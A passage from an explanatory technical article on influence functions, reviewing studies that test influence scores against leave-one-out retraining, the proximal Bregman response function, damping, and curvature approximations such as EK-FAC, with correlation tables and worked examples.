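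The evidence that high curvature lowers the correlation is also indirect. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue rose with depth while the correlation fell. In one deeper network, raising the weight decay factor from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and raised the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. But a second-order expansion of a quadratic loss is exact, however high the curvature. The expansion's error depends on how fast the curvature changes as the parameters move, which the largest eigenvalue doesn't measure.

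### From a small network to ResNet-50

Basu and colleagues then tested networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time and retrained from a warm start for 6% of the original number of steps. The two queries were the test image with the highest loss and an image with median loss. The table gives the Spearman correlations. They left the small network out of the CIFAR-10 tests because its accuracy there was poor.

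| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
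| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The first column supports the claim about depth, but other columns fit it less well. On CIFAR-10 without weight decay, ResNet18 reached 0.69, while LeNet, a much shallower network, reached 0.09. Removing weight decay also improved the results for ResNet18 and both VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the opposite of its effect on Iris. The ranking of networks can also depend on which correlation is used. On MNIST with the highest-loss query, VGG13 has a higher Spearman correlation than ResNet18, but ResNet18 has the higher Pearson correlation, 0.49 against 0.34.

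The deeper networks did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and Basu and colleagues attribute this to less over-parameterization on CIFAR-10. The two datasets have about the same number of images, so this explanation works only if over-parameterization means having more parameters than the difficulty of the task requires.

Many of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. With 40 images, two unrelated lists fairly often have rank correlations as large as about 0.31, and most of the MNIST figures below the first two rows are within that range. Each figure also depends on a single query. In a separate test on the small network, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

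An appendix gives results for several queries at once. With eight test images, the small MNIST network had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78. In a similar test of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.11. These results are better evidence of a difference between small and large networks than any single row of the table, although the datasets also differ.

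### Two more epochs on ImageNet

The largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images. Basu and colleagues picked two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster, and found the 50 training images with the highest estimated influence on each. They removed these training images one at a time, retraining for two epochs each time, about 5% of the original training time. The correlations between the estimated influences and the effects measured by retraining were all below 0.15.

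Basu and colleagues then trained the original model for two more epochs without removing any training images. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. They don't say which change belongs to which image, but the gila monster's loss started at 0.081 and can't have fallen by 0.679, so the drop must be in the fox's loss, which started at 2.634. They argue that changes of this size can hide the effect of removing one image.

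But a constant shift doesn't change a correlation, so the extra training lowers the correlation only if its effect varies between runs. Basu and colleagues saw high variability in their retraining results, which suggests that the effect does vary, but they would have needed to repeat the same deletion several times to measure how much of the variability was random. Without that measurement, the low ImageNet correlations are weak evidence against the influence formula, since even a perfect prediction of an image's average effect would correlate poorly with results that are mostly noise.

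### How the choice of test changes the correlation

A correlation depends on how much the true effects vary as well as on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 3, the Pearson correlation is 0.95. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the correlation is only 0.29, although the errors are the same size.

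On the small MNIST network with weight decay, influence scores agreed well with retraining for the 100 most influential images, but much less well for 100 images around the 30th percentile of influence. Basu and colleagues conclude that only the top scores are precise. But the results would be much the same if all the scores were equally precise and the effects of the lower-ranked images were too small to measure.

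The choice of query has a similar effect. An influence score is proportional to the query's gradient, and an image that the network classifies confidently and correctly has a gradient close to zero. A high-loss query therefore tends to produce larger effects, which are easier to distinguish from noise. In the table above, the median-loss query did worse than the highest-loss query in nine of eleven comparisons. Tests that use only the highest-loss image probably overstate how well influence scores work for typical queries.

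The VGG13 result mentioned earlier comes from a harder test, in which Bae and colleagues removed 20 random images from a tenth of MNIST. They ran the test on five networks, from both cold and warm starts. The warm-start runs lasted half as long as the original training, compared with 6% as long in the tests by Basu and colleagues.

| Network | Cold start, Pearson | Cold start, Spearman | Warm start, Pearson | Warm start, Spearman |
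|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

With 20 images, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction. Only AlexNet with a warm start clearly exceeds that on both measures. VGG13 with a warm start had a Spearman correlation of −0.51, compared with 0.44 for the 40 most influential images in the earlier study. The two studies also used different amounts of data and weight decay, so the choice of images may not explain the whole difference.

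Basu and colleagues also disagree with Bae and colleagues about cold and warm starts. Basu and colleagues found similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch (a cold start) or from the trained parameters (a warm start), and took this as support for using the warm start, which takes less computation. Bae and colleagues argue that earlier tests relied on strong weight decay or on training to convergence, both of which make the two kinds of retraining more alike. If so, influence functions, which already looked fragile in those tests, would have done worse under ordinary training.

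A short warm-start run keeps the model close to the trained parameters, where the formula is supposed to apply, but it may stop before the model has responded fully along flat directions. A longer run allows a fuller response, but also more drift unrelated to the missing image.

### A replication with 50 repeats

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. Neither width nor depth had a significant effect on the Spearman correlation averaged over these runs. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. They write in the main text that the largest eigenvalue still grew with width and depth, which would count against curvature as the cause, but in a figure caption they report no significant difference in the eigenvalue.

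In their replication, Epifano and colleagues changed the number of runs and removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss instead of the most influential ones. They also retrained only the last layer of the network and computed influence only for that layer. With the other layers fixed, the last layer of a classifier is essentially a logistic regression, for which influence functions should work well. In the depth experiment, every hidden layer had five units, so the last layer had 15 weights and three biases however deep the network was. Their result weakens the evidence from Iris, but it doesn't show that depth leaves influence estimates unharmed when the whole network can change.

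Their tests on larger networks agreed with the original paper. They tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the accuracy of the estimates fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over each weight, had given the best estimates on Iris but had no clear advantage here.

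Epifano and colleagues blame the validation procedure for these failures, and one of their objections is to the use of Spearman correlation. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85. In a tiny Iris network, the estimates follow the true changes apart from their scale, while in an MNIST network they differ substantially. A high Spearman correlation is therefore not good evidence that the predicted sizes are right. But this objection doesn't explain a low one, because a method that gets the sizes right will also get the order right.

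Their objection to warm-start retraining is stronger. When they retrained the Iris network, the loss on the query settled smoothly, but on MNIST it jumped sharply, which they interpret as the model leaving the minimum it had reached. A local expansion around that minimum can't predict where the model went next. The jumps could also depend on the learning rate during retraining, so a different rate might make the test fairer.

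Removing one example has less effect when the training set is larger. Removing a flower from Iris changes its weight in the training objective by about 0.0067, compared with about 0.000017 for an image in MNIST and less than one millionth for an image in ImageNet. A smaller change makes the linear approximation more accurate in theory, but it also makes the effect harder to distinguish from noise.

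Epifano and colleagues conclude that the tests are flawed and that a failed test is not evidence that influence functions are uninformative. They admit that they could not determine exactly where or why the procedures go wrong. Their argument leaves the accuracy of influence functions in large networks unknown.

### Very wide networks and weak regularization

Theory gives one reason the formula can fail even if retraining has no noise. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied networks with one very wide hidden layer. They used neural tangent kernel theory, which shows that training an infinitely wide network by gradient descent is equivalent to kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. An exact formula gives the effect of removing an example from a kernel regression.

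This kernel formula was compared with actual retraining on networks with 10,000 to 80,000 hidden units. Each network learned to separate two classes of images from 5,000 examples, with squared error as the loss and a penalty on moving away from the initial parameters. For the 40 most influential images, the Pearson correlations were at least 0.97 and the Spearman correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.97, with better results in wider networks. These figures are for the kernel formula, so they are not evidence that the usual Hessian-based formula works in wide networks.

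In fact, Zhang and Zhang show that the Hessian-based formula can be badly wrong there. Let $r_q$ be the trained model's error on the query, $r_i$ its error on training example $i$, and $r_i^{-i}$ the error it would make on that example if it had never trained on it. Then, apart from a small quadratic term,

$$\text{true effect}\approx\alpha\,r_q\,r_i^{-i},\qquad\text{predicted effect}=\alpha\,r_q\,r_i,$$

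where $\alpha$ measures how much the model relies on example $i$ when it makes a prediction for the query. The influence formula uses the error on an example that the model has already fitted. An over-parameterized network can fit nearly all its training examples, so $r_i$ may be close to zero even when removing the example would have a large effect.

For kernel regression, a standard identity, $r_i=(1-h_i)\,r_i^{-i}$, relates the two errors. The term $h_i$ is the example's leverage, the amount by which the model's prediction for that example changes when its label changes by 1. The influence formula therefore underestimates the true effect by a fraction $h_i$. In the earlier example of fitting a mean to four numbers, each number had a leverage of 1/4, so every predicted change was a quarter too small.

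Zhang and Zhang prove that the missing share is at least

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda},$$

again apart from the quadratic term, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. If $\lambda$ is a tenth of $\lambda_{\min}$, the formula misses at least 91% of the effect. Their measured errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 followed this bound well over a range of penalties. The bound supports the original finding that regularization matters, and it gives a reason that has nothing to do with the solver or with the network being nonlinear in its parameters.

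The ranking would still be correct if every example had the same leverage, but leverage varies. Suppose removing one image would change the query's loss by 1 and removing another would change it by 5, and their leverages are 0.9 and 0.99. The formula predicts changes of 0.1 and 0.05, which puts the images in the wrong order. Zhang and Zhang also found larger relative errors for training images with few others like them, which is a problem for anyone who uses influence functions to find unusual examples.

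It is uncertain how far these results extend to ordinary classifiers. Zhang and Zhang trained only the first layer of each network, and their main theorem requires the width to grow with at least the eighth power of the number of examples. For 5,000 images that is about $4\times10^{29}$ units, while their widest network had 80,000. Their experiments suggest that the theory works at much smaller widths, but only for shallow networks with squared error.

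### Results from 2025

Recent work has confirmed that the classic scores poorly predict the effect of removing a single image in modern classifiers. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 20 epochs, then retrained it without each, in turn, of the 30 images that a given method scored highest. Scores from Koh and Liang's method had a Pearson correlation with the actual changes of 0.328 under stochastic gradient descent and 0.357 under the Adam optimizer. With EK-FAC, the correlations were 0.354 and 0.389. Tan and colleagues' own method, which follows the model through training, reached 0.752 and 0.727.

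These numbers come from researchers promoting a competing method, who had less reason to tune the older ones. Each method was also tested on its own set of 30 images, so the results aren't directly comparable. With so few images, a measured correlation of 0.35 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.6. Still, the gap between the old and new methods is large, which suggests that retraining this network has predictable effects that the classic scores mostly miss.

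Noise remains part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues call leave-one-out influence very noisy, and Hong and colleagues cite work that traces much of the error to random initialization and training. But Tan and colleagues also computed the linear datamodeling score, which tests predictions of larger effects. Koh and Liang's method scored below 0.01 with either optimizer, EK-FAC scored about 0.05, and TRAK scored 0.24. Random variation between training runs affects all three methods, so it can't explain the difference between them.

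The role of depth is less settled. Bae and colleagues varied the depth of a multilayer perceptron on MNIST and found no strong relationship between depth and any of the sources of error they measured. They also found that the linear approximation became more accurate as the network got wider, which doesn't fit the idea that influence estimates fail for wide networks because the Taylor error grows. Deeper networks in these studies usually also differ in architecture and parameter count, and often need different training settings. According to Hong and colleagues, nobody before them had measured how errors in approximating the curvature affect the quality of influence scores across depths and widths.

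## Five gaps between influence scores and retraining

An influence score can differ from the result of retraining because the score is a poor estimate, or because the two measure different things. Bae and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by dividing the difference between retraining and an influence estimate into five steps, each of which changes one thing. They then measured how much each step changed the network's outputs.

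Three of the steps change the objective or the point where training starts. Bae and colleagues call the resulting differences "gaps" because they are differences between correct solutions to different problems. The other two steps introduce errors by approximating an exact solution. In most of Bae and colleagues' experiments, the gaps were far larger than the errors, and they concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind.

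In the formulas below, $\theta_0$ denotes the random initial parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the parameters at which training stopped, which may not be a minimum. As before, $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on the example $z$, and setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ deletes $z$.

### The warm-start gap

Cold-start and warm-start retraining minimize the same objective,

$$J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta),$$

but the first begins at $\theta_0$ and the second at $\tilde\theta$. The warm-start gap is the difference between the models they reach.

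A linear model with two parameters is enough to produce it. The first training example has input $(1,0)$ and the second has input $(0,1)$, so each depends on only one parameter. Both have target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ reaches $(1,1)$, which fits both examples exactly. Now delete the second example:

| Method | Parameters | Output on the deleted example |
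|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Warm-start retraining | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Influence formula | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Proximal Bregman response function | (1, 1) | 1 |

In the cold-start run, training on the remaining example never changes the second parameter, so it stays at 0. In the warm-start run, the remaining example is already fitted at the start, so no parameters change. The influence formula also predicts no change, because it multiplies the inverse Hessian by the gradient of the deleted example's loss, which is zero when that example is fitted. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), defined below, gives no change for the same reason.

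With both examples present, this problem satisfies every assumption of the influence formula. The optimum is unique, training has reached it, and the Hessian is invertible. Reducing the second example's weight from one half to any smaller positive number leaves the best parameters at $(1,1)$, exactly as the formula predicts. Deleting the example sets its weight to zero, which leaves the second parameter unconstrained, so its value after retraining depends on where training started.

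Someone asking why the model outputs 1 on the input $(0,1)$ would surely name the second example, but its influence score is zero. In a real network, examples share parameters, so the failure is rarely total. It should be worst for unusual examples that the network has memorized. Zhang and Zhang's leverage result is consistent with this, since the deleted example here has a leverage of 1 and the formula misses all of its effect.

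### The proximity gap and the meaning of damping

The next step adds a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters:

$$J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert^2.$$

Suppose for now that $\tilde\theta$ is a minimum. The penalty doesn't move the solution at $\epsilon=0$, but it adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. The slope of the response function becomes

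$$-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta),$$

which is the influence formula with damping. Bae and colleagues conclude that damping changes the target, from ordinary warm-start retraining to retraining with this penalty. The proximity gap is the difference between the two.

In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, deleting the 10 lowers the fit by 2. With a penalty of $\lambda=1$, it lowers the fit by only 0.86. In a model with many parameters the penalty also changes the balance between directions. Along a direction with curvature $c$, the damped formula keeps a fraction $c/(c+\lambda)$ of the undamped change:

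| Curvature | Fraction kept, damping 0.001 | Fraction kept, damping 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | 100% | 98% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.2% |
| 0.0001 | 9% | 0.002% |

Researchers have used damping values across this whole range. Bae and colleagues set damping to 0.001 for most of their networks, while Klochkov and Liu assumed 5 when they calculated settings for ResNets and language models. The curvature of 270 in the table is the largest in their ResNet-18.

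*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses influence scores to choose examples of a concept for steering a language model. In its interpretation, the damped inverse shrinks changes in directions where a small step would strongly alter the model's predictions on the reference data. An example therefore gets a large score if extra weight on it would promote the concept without changing much else. As the damping grows, this correction fades and the score reduces to gradient similarity, the dot product of the two gradients.

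The two extremes can produce very different rankings. In the logistic regression that Li and colleagues trained on pictures of clothing, the ranking from one gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from the inverse Hessian. Damping moves a score from the inverse-Hessian extreme towards the gradient-step one, so its value can affect which examples rank highest, although papers often treat it as a numerical setting.

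Bae and colleagues also relate the penalty to early stopping, which has a similar effect when the loss is quadratic. On this reading, minimizing the penalized objective approximates changing the example's weight and then running gradient descent from the trained parameters for a limited number of steps. This is perhaps the most intuitive interpretation, although the number of steps is as arbitrary as the damping.

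### The non-convergence gap and the PBRF

If training stopped early, $\tilde\theta$ does not minimize $J$, and minimizing the penalized objective moves the parameters away from $\tilde\theta$ even when no example's weight changes. Suppose again that training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped at 5 instead of reaching the mean of 4. If we delete the 1 and train to convergence, the deletion raises the fit by 1 and the extra training lowers it by 1, so the fit stays at 5 and the 1 appears to have had no influence.

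Bae and colleagues remove the effect of extra training by replacing $J$ with a term that $\tilde\theta$ already minimizes. They build it from the Bregman divergence. Write $L_i(y)$ for the loss on training example $i$ when the network outputs $y$, and $\tilde y_i$ for what the trained network outputs on that example. Then

$$D_i(y,\tilde y_i)=L_i(y)-L_i(\tilde y_i)-\nabla L_i(\tilde y_i)^{\top}(y-\tilde y_i).$$

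This is the height of the loss at $y$ above the tangent at $\tilde y_i$. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the output hasn't changed.

When the loss is half the squared error, the divergence doesn't depend on the target. Suppose the target is 10, the trained model outputs 5 and a changed model outputs 4. The loss rises by 5.5, from 12.5 to 18, and the tangent accounts for 5 of that. The divergence is the remaining 0.5, which is half the squared distance between the two outputs. For cross-entropy, the divergence equals, up to a constant, the loss with the trained network's predicted probabilities as the labels.

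The PBRF uses the average divergence in place of the average loss:

$$\theta^b(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\tilde\theta,x_i)\big)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the network's output on the input $x_i$. The terms have different jobs:

- The average divergence penalizes changes to the network's predictions on the training data.
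- The middle term changes the weight of $z$. With $\epsilon=-1/n$, it rewards a higher loss on $z$, which is how the deletion enters.
- The final term is the damping penalty, which penalizes changes to the parameters themselves.

At $\epsilon=0$, the solution is $\tilde\theta$, even if training had not converged. The non-convergence gap is the difference between this solution and the solution when the first term is the ordinary training loss.

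In the example that stopped at 5, with no damping, the PBRF raises the fit to 6.33 when we delete the 1 and lowers it to 3.33 when we delete the 10. The influence formula gives 6 and 3.75, so its changes are again a quarter too small.

The average divergence still includes the example $z$ even when the middle term deletes it, so the PBRF differs from a model that never saw $z$. It describes a trained model that is pushed away from the label of $z$ while the divergence penalizes changes to its predictions, including its prediction for $z$.

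### From the PBRF to the influence formula

The linearized PBRF replaces three curved pieces of the objective with simpler ones. Let $\delta=\theta-\tilde\theta$ be the change in the parameters.

1. Replace the network with its tangent, so that the output on $x_i$ changes by $A_i\delta$. The matrix $A_i$, called the Jacobian, holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters.
2. Replace the loss with a quadratic function of the outputs. If $C_i$ is its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the outputs, the divergence becomes $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}A_i^{\top}C_iA_i\delta$. (The quadratic that Bae and colleagues print lacks the factor of ½, which the result needs.)
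3. Replace the loss on $z$ with its tangent, $\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta)^{\top}\delta$, leaving out a constant.

Averaging the second expression over the training data gives $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}G\delta$, where

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i^{\top}C_iA_i$$

is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The whole objective is now

$$\tfrac12\delta^{\top}G\delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta)^{\top}\delta+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

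Setting its gradient to zero gives $(G+\lambda I)\delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta)=0$, so

$$\delta=-\epsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta).$$

This is the influence formula with damping added and $G$ in place of $H$. It has no term for the average gradient of the training loss, even though $\tilde\theta$ need not be a minimum.

The ordinary Hessian is $G$ plus a second part, which multiplies the curvature of each network output by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The second part is what can make curvature negative. Take a model with two weights whose output is their product, $ab$, with target 1 and half the squared error as the loss. At $a=b=0.5$,

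$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.5\\-0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $H$ are 0.75 and −0.25, and those of $G$ are 0.5 and 0. The Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, because each term then has the form $A^{\top}CA$, where $C$ has no negative eigenvalues. It can still have zero eigenvalues, as it does here, so it needs damping too.

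$G$ is exact for the PBRF, although researchers often describe it as an approximation to $H$. The divergence's gradient with respect to the outputs is $\nabla L_i(y)-\nabla L_i(\tilde y_i)$, which is zero at the trained network, so the second part of the Hessian vanishes there even if the network is highly nonlinear. Dixon and colleagues therefore describe the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. The linearization error comes only from following the tangent to $\epsilon=-1/n$.

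That error can still be large for an example with high leverage. In the earlier model with two parameters, if training left the second parameter at 0.99 instead of 1 and the damping is 0.001, the influence formula predicts that deleting the second example lowers the parameter to 0.98. Under the exact PBRF, it falls to −4.01. The divergence and deletion terms cancel for this parameter except for a small constant gradient, and only the damping limits how far the parameter moves. The PBRF resembles neither form of retraining, since a warm start would leave the parameter at 0.99 and a cold start would return it to 0.

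The fifth gap, solver error, is the difference between the exact inverse of $G+\lambda I$ and what an algorithm such as LiSSA returns after a finite number of steps.

### Twenty deletions per network

Bae and colleagues measured all five differences on models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer. For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. They ran cold-start retraining for one and a half times the original number of epochs, keeping the original initialization and, until the extra epochs began, the original batch order. They ran warm-start retraining and optimized each of the other objectives from the trained parameters for half the original number of epochs. They computed the influence estimates with LiSSA.

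The table gives the average distance between the outputs of consecutive models on the training data. The perceptron and the image classifiers used a tenth of MNIST, and the autoencoder used all of it. The transformer was a language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

| Model | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
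|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Autoencoder | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13 | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20 | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
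| Transformer | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In most rows, each of the three gaps is larger than the errors. AlexNet is an exception, because its proximity gap is smaller than its solver error. The transformer, the model most like those researchers now care about, has the largest errors, but they are still several times smaller than its gaps.

These distances are less informative about single examples than they look. The table omits how far the PBRF moved from the original network. If deleting one example with a damping penalty barely changes the outputs, an error of 0.001 could be a large part of the effect. The warm-start gap is hard to interpret because two training runs can end in different places for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. The set-up included no cold-start run with the full dataset, which would show how much of the gap this explains. The perceptron's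 warm-start gap of 0.208 also has a reported spread of 0.732, so a few of the 20 deletions probably produced most of the gap.

Correlations avoid the problem of scale. For the MNIST networks, Bae and colleagues correlated influence estimates of the change in test loss with the change under each target. The cold-start and warm-start correlations are repeated from earlier.

| Network | Cold start, Pearson | Warm start, Pearson | PBRF, Pearson | PBRF, Spearman |
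|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The contrast between retraining and the PBRF is too large and consistent to be due to chance, even with only 20 deletions per network. The weakest result is LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52. With 20 examples, the true value could be between about 0.1 and 0.8. LeNet's Pearson correlation is 0.93, which suggests that a few large effects agree closely while the order of the rest is much less reliable. An appendix lists the MNIST perceptron again, with a cold-start Pearson correlation of −0.10 instead of −0.55 and a PBRF Spearman correlation of 0.91 instead of 0.99. The other four figures are identical, so a misprint seems likely, and the conclusion is the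 same with either set of figures.

The study that called influence functions fragile used the ordinary Hessian, so Bae and colleagues repeated part of their own analysis with that matrix. For multilayer perceptrons on four datasets, the influence estimates had Pearson correlations with the PBRF of 0.85 to 0.98 and Spearman correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. The choice of curvature matrix therefore doesn't explain why the two papers reached different conclusions.

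They also varied the training settings of the MNIST perceptron. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy. More damping brought influence scores closer to the PBRF by reducing the solver and linearization errors, but it also widened the proximity gap, moving the PBRF further from retraining.

### Do cold-start and warm-start retraining agree?

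Basu and colleagues defended warm-start retraining on the grounds that it gave similar correlations to retraining from scratch. They also found that the two methods ended at nearby parameters. But the output distances that Bae and colleagues measured suggest that the choice of method matters, since the warm-start gap was the largest of the five for LeNet, AlexNet and the autoencoder.

Similar correlations with the influence scores are weak evidence that two retraining methods agree. If each method's results have a correlation of 0.3 with the scores, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. A small distance between the two methods' parameters is also inconclusive, because deleting one example may change the parameters by even less. To show agreement, Basu and colleagues would have needed to compare the effects of individual deletions under the two methods.

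The difference may also come partly from weight decay, which makes warm-start and cold-start retraining more alike. Basu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.001 for their larger networks, while Bae and colleagues used half that for their image classifiers and none for the perceptrons. For a network with little weight decay, a warm-start test may not predict the result of cold-start retraining.

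### Does agreement with the PBRF vindicate the formula?

Influence scores correlate highly with the PBRF partly because Bae and colleagues chose an objective whose linearization is the damped Gauss-Newton formula. Comparing the two can therefore reveal only linearization error and solver error. A correlation of 0.98 means these errors are small, but it isn't evidence that the PBRF is worth estimating.

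Li and colleagues unintentionally show how easy it is to find a target that a method matches. They construct an artificial update under which one example's influence on another exactly equals the similarity between the two examples' features, a score that doesn't use the training labels. Increasing the damping $\lambda$ also produces a match, because the PBRF and the influence formula both turn into a single small gradient step and agree perfectly, however uninformative that step is.

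The PBRF is still useful for checking a solver's accuracy. Bae and colleagues wanted a well-defined quantity against which to test a new solver, because retraining results mix solver error with other sources of disagreement. Computing the PBRF takes a short run of ordinary optimization, without special regularization or training to convergence. Li and colleagues recommend more generally that a disagreement between an estimator and a reference be called an error only when both involve the same behaviour, the same change to the data and the same training process. Grosse and colleagues follow this approach when they check EK-FAC against the PBRF.

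The case for using the PBRF as a substitute for retraining depends on the gap, and it is strongest for non-convergence. Someone who deletes an example wants to know what the deletion did, and progress from extra epochs obscures that effect. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than leave-one-out retraining in this respect, and one of their experiments supports the claim without relying on the PBRF.

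In that experiment, they continued training twice from the same parameters using the real training loss, once with all the data and once without the chosen example. They added the difference between the two sets of final parameters to the original parameters and measured the resulting change in test loss. The table gives Pearson correlations between these changes and influence scores computed from the ordinary Hessian.

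| Dataset | Warm-start retraining | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Subtracting the same amount of progress from every result would leave a correlation unchanged, so that alone can't explain the improvement. The correlation probably improves because measuring the shift at the original parameters removes another effect of extra training, which changes the query's gradient and therefore how much a given parameter shift changes its loss. These are small perceptrons with 20 deletions each, but the middle column is better evidence for influence functions than the last one, because its target wasn't designed to match the formula.

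The proximity gap is harder to defend because each value of $\lambda$ defines a different PBRF, and no one who asks where a behaviour came from has a particular value in mind. A user can at least vary the damping and check whether the ranking changes.

The warm-start gap matters most to anyone who wants to know where a behaviour came from. The PBRF concerns small changes to a finished model, and in the two-parameter example it assigns no influence to the only training example that taught the model its answer. A user who wants to know about training from scratch is asking a different question, which the PBRF doesn't answer.

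Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions don't need an exact prediction of retraining. They gave random labels to a tenth of the examples in a small MNIST training set and ranked the examples by self-influence. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found over 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions also did much better than checking at random. These results support using both methods to clean data, but they are weaker evidence that either can trace a model's behaviour to its sources, since TracIn finds bad labels without using curvature.

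Leave-one-out retraining has limits as a standard too. It is noisy, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that it can miss effects that appear only when many examples are removed together. They instead test influence scores on language models by removing every sentence with a chosen property, retraining to confirm that the model had learned the property from those sentences, and checking whether high scores identify them. Scores can fail such a test even if they match the PBRF perfectly.

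The PBRF has nevertheless become a common way to explain what influence scores estimate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a response to the unrealistic assumptions behind the original formula. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends this interpretation to groups of examples.

Grosse and colleagues, who also adopt the PBRF, acknowledge that they checked how well their estimates matched it, but not how well it captures the aspects of training they ultimately wanted to understand. Because the PBRF describes only small changes around the trained parameters, they expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits and large-scale reorganizations of a model's internal representations.

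## Approximating curvature in large models

LiSSA solves for one query at a time, and each can take thousands of steps. Grosse and colleagues instead fitted a compact approximation of the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ that they could invert directly. They fitted it once per model and reused it for every query, which let them compute influence scores for four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work on influence functions had 300 million parameters.

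EK-FAC refines an older curvature approximation called K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse developed in 2015 to speed up training. Both rely on the form of the gradient within a single layer.

### The gradient of one layer

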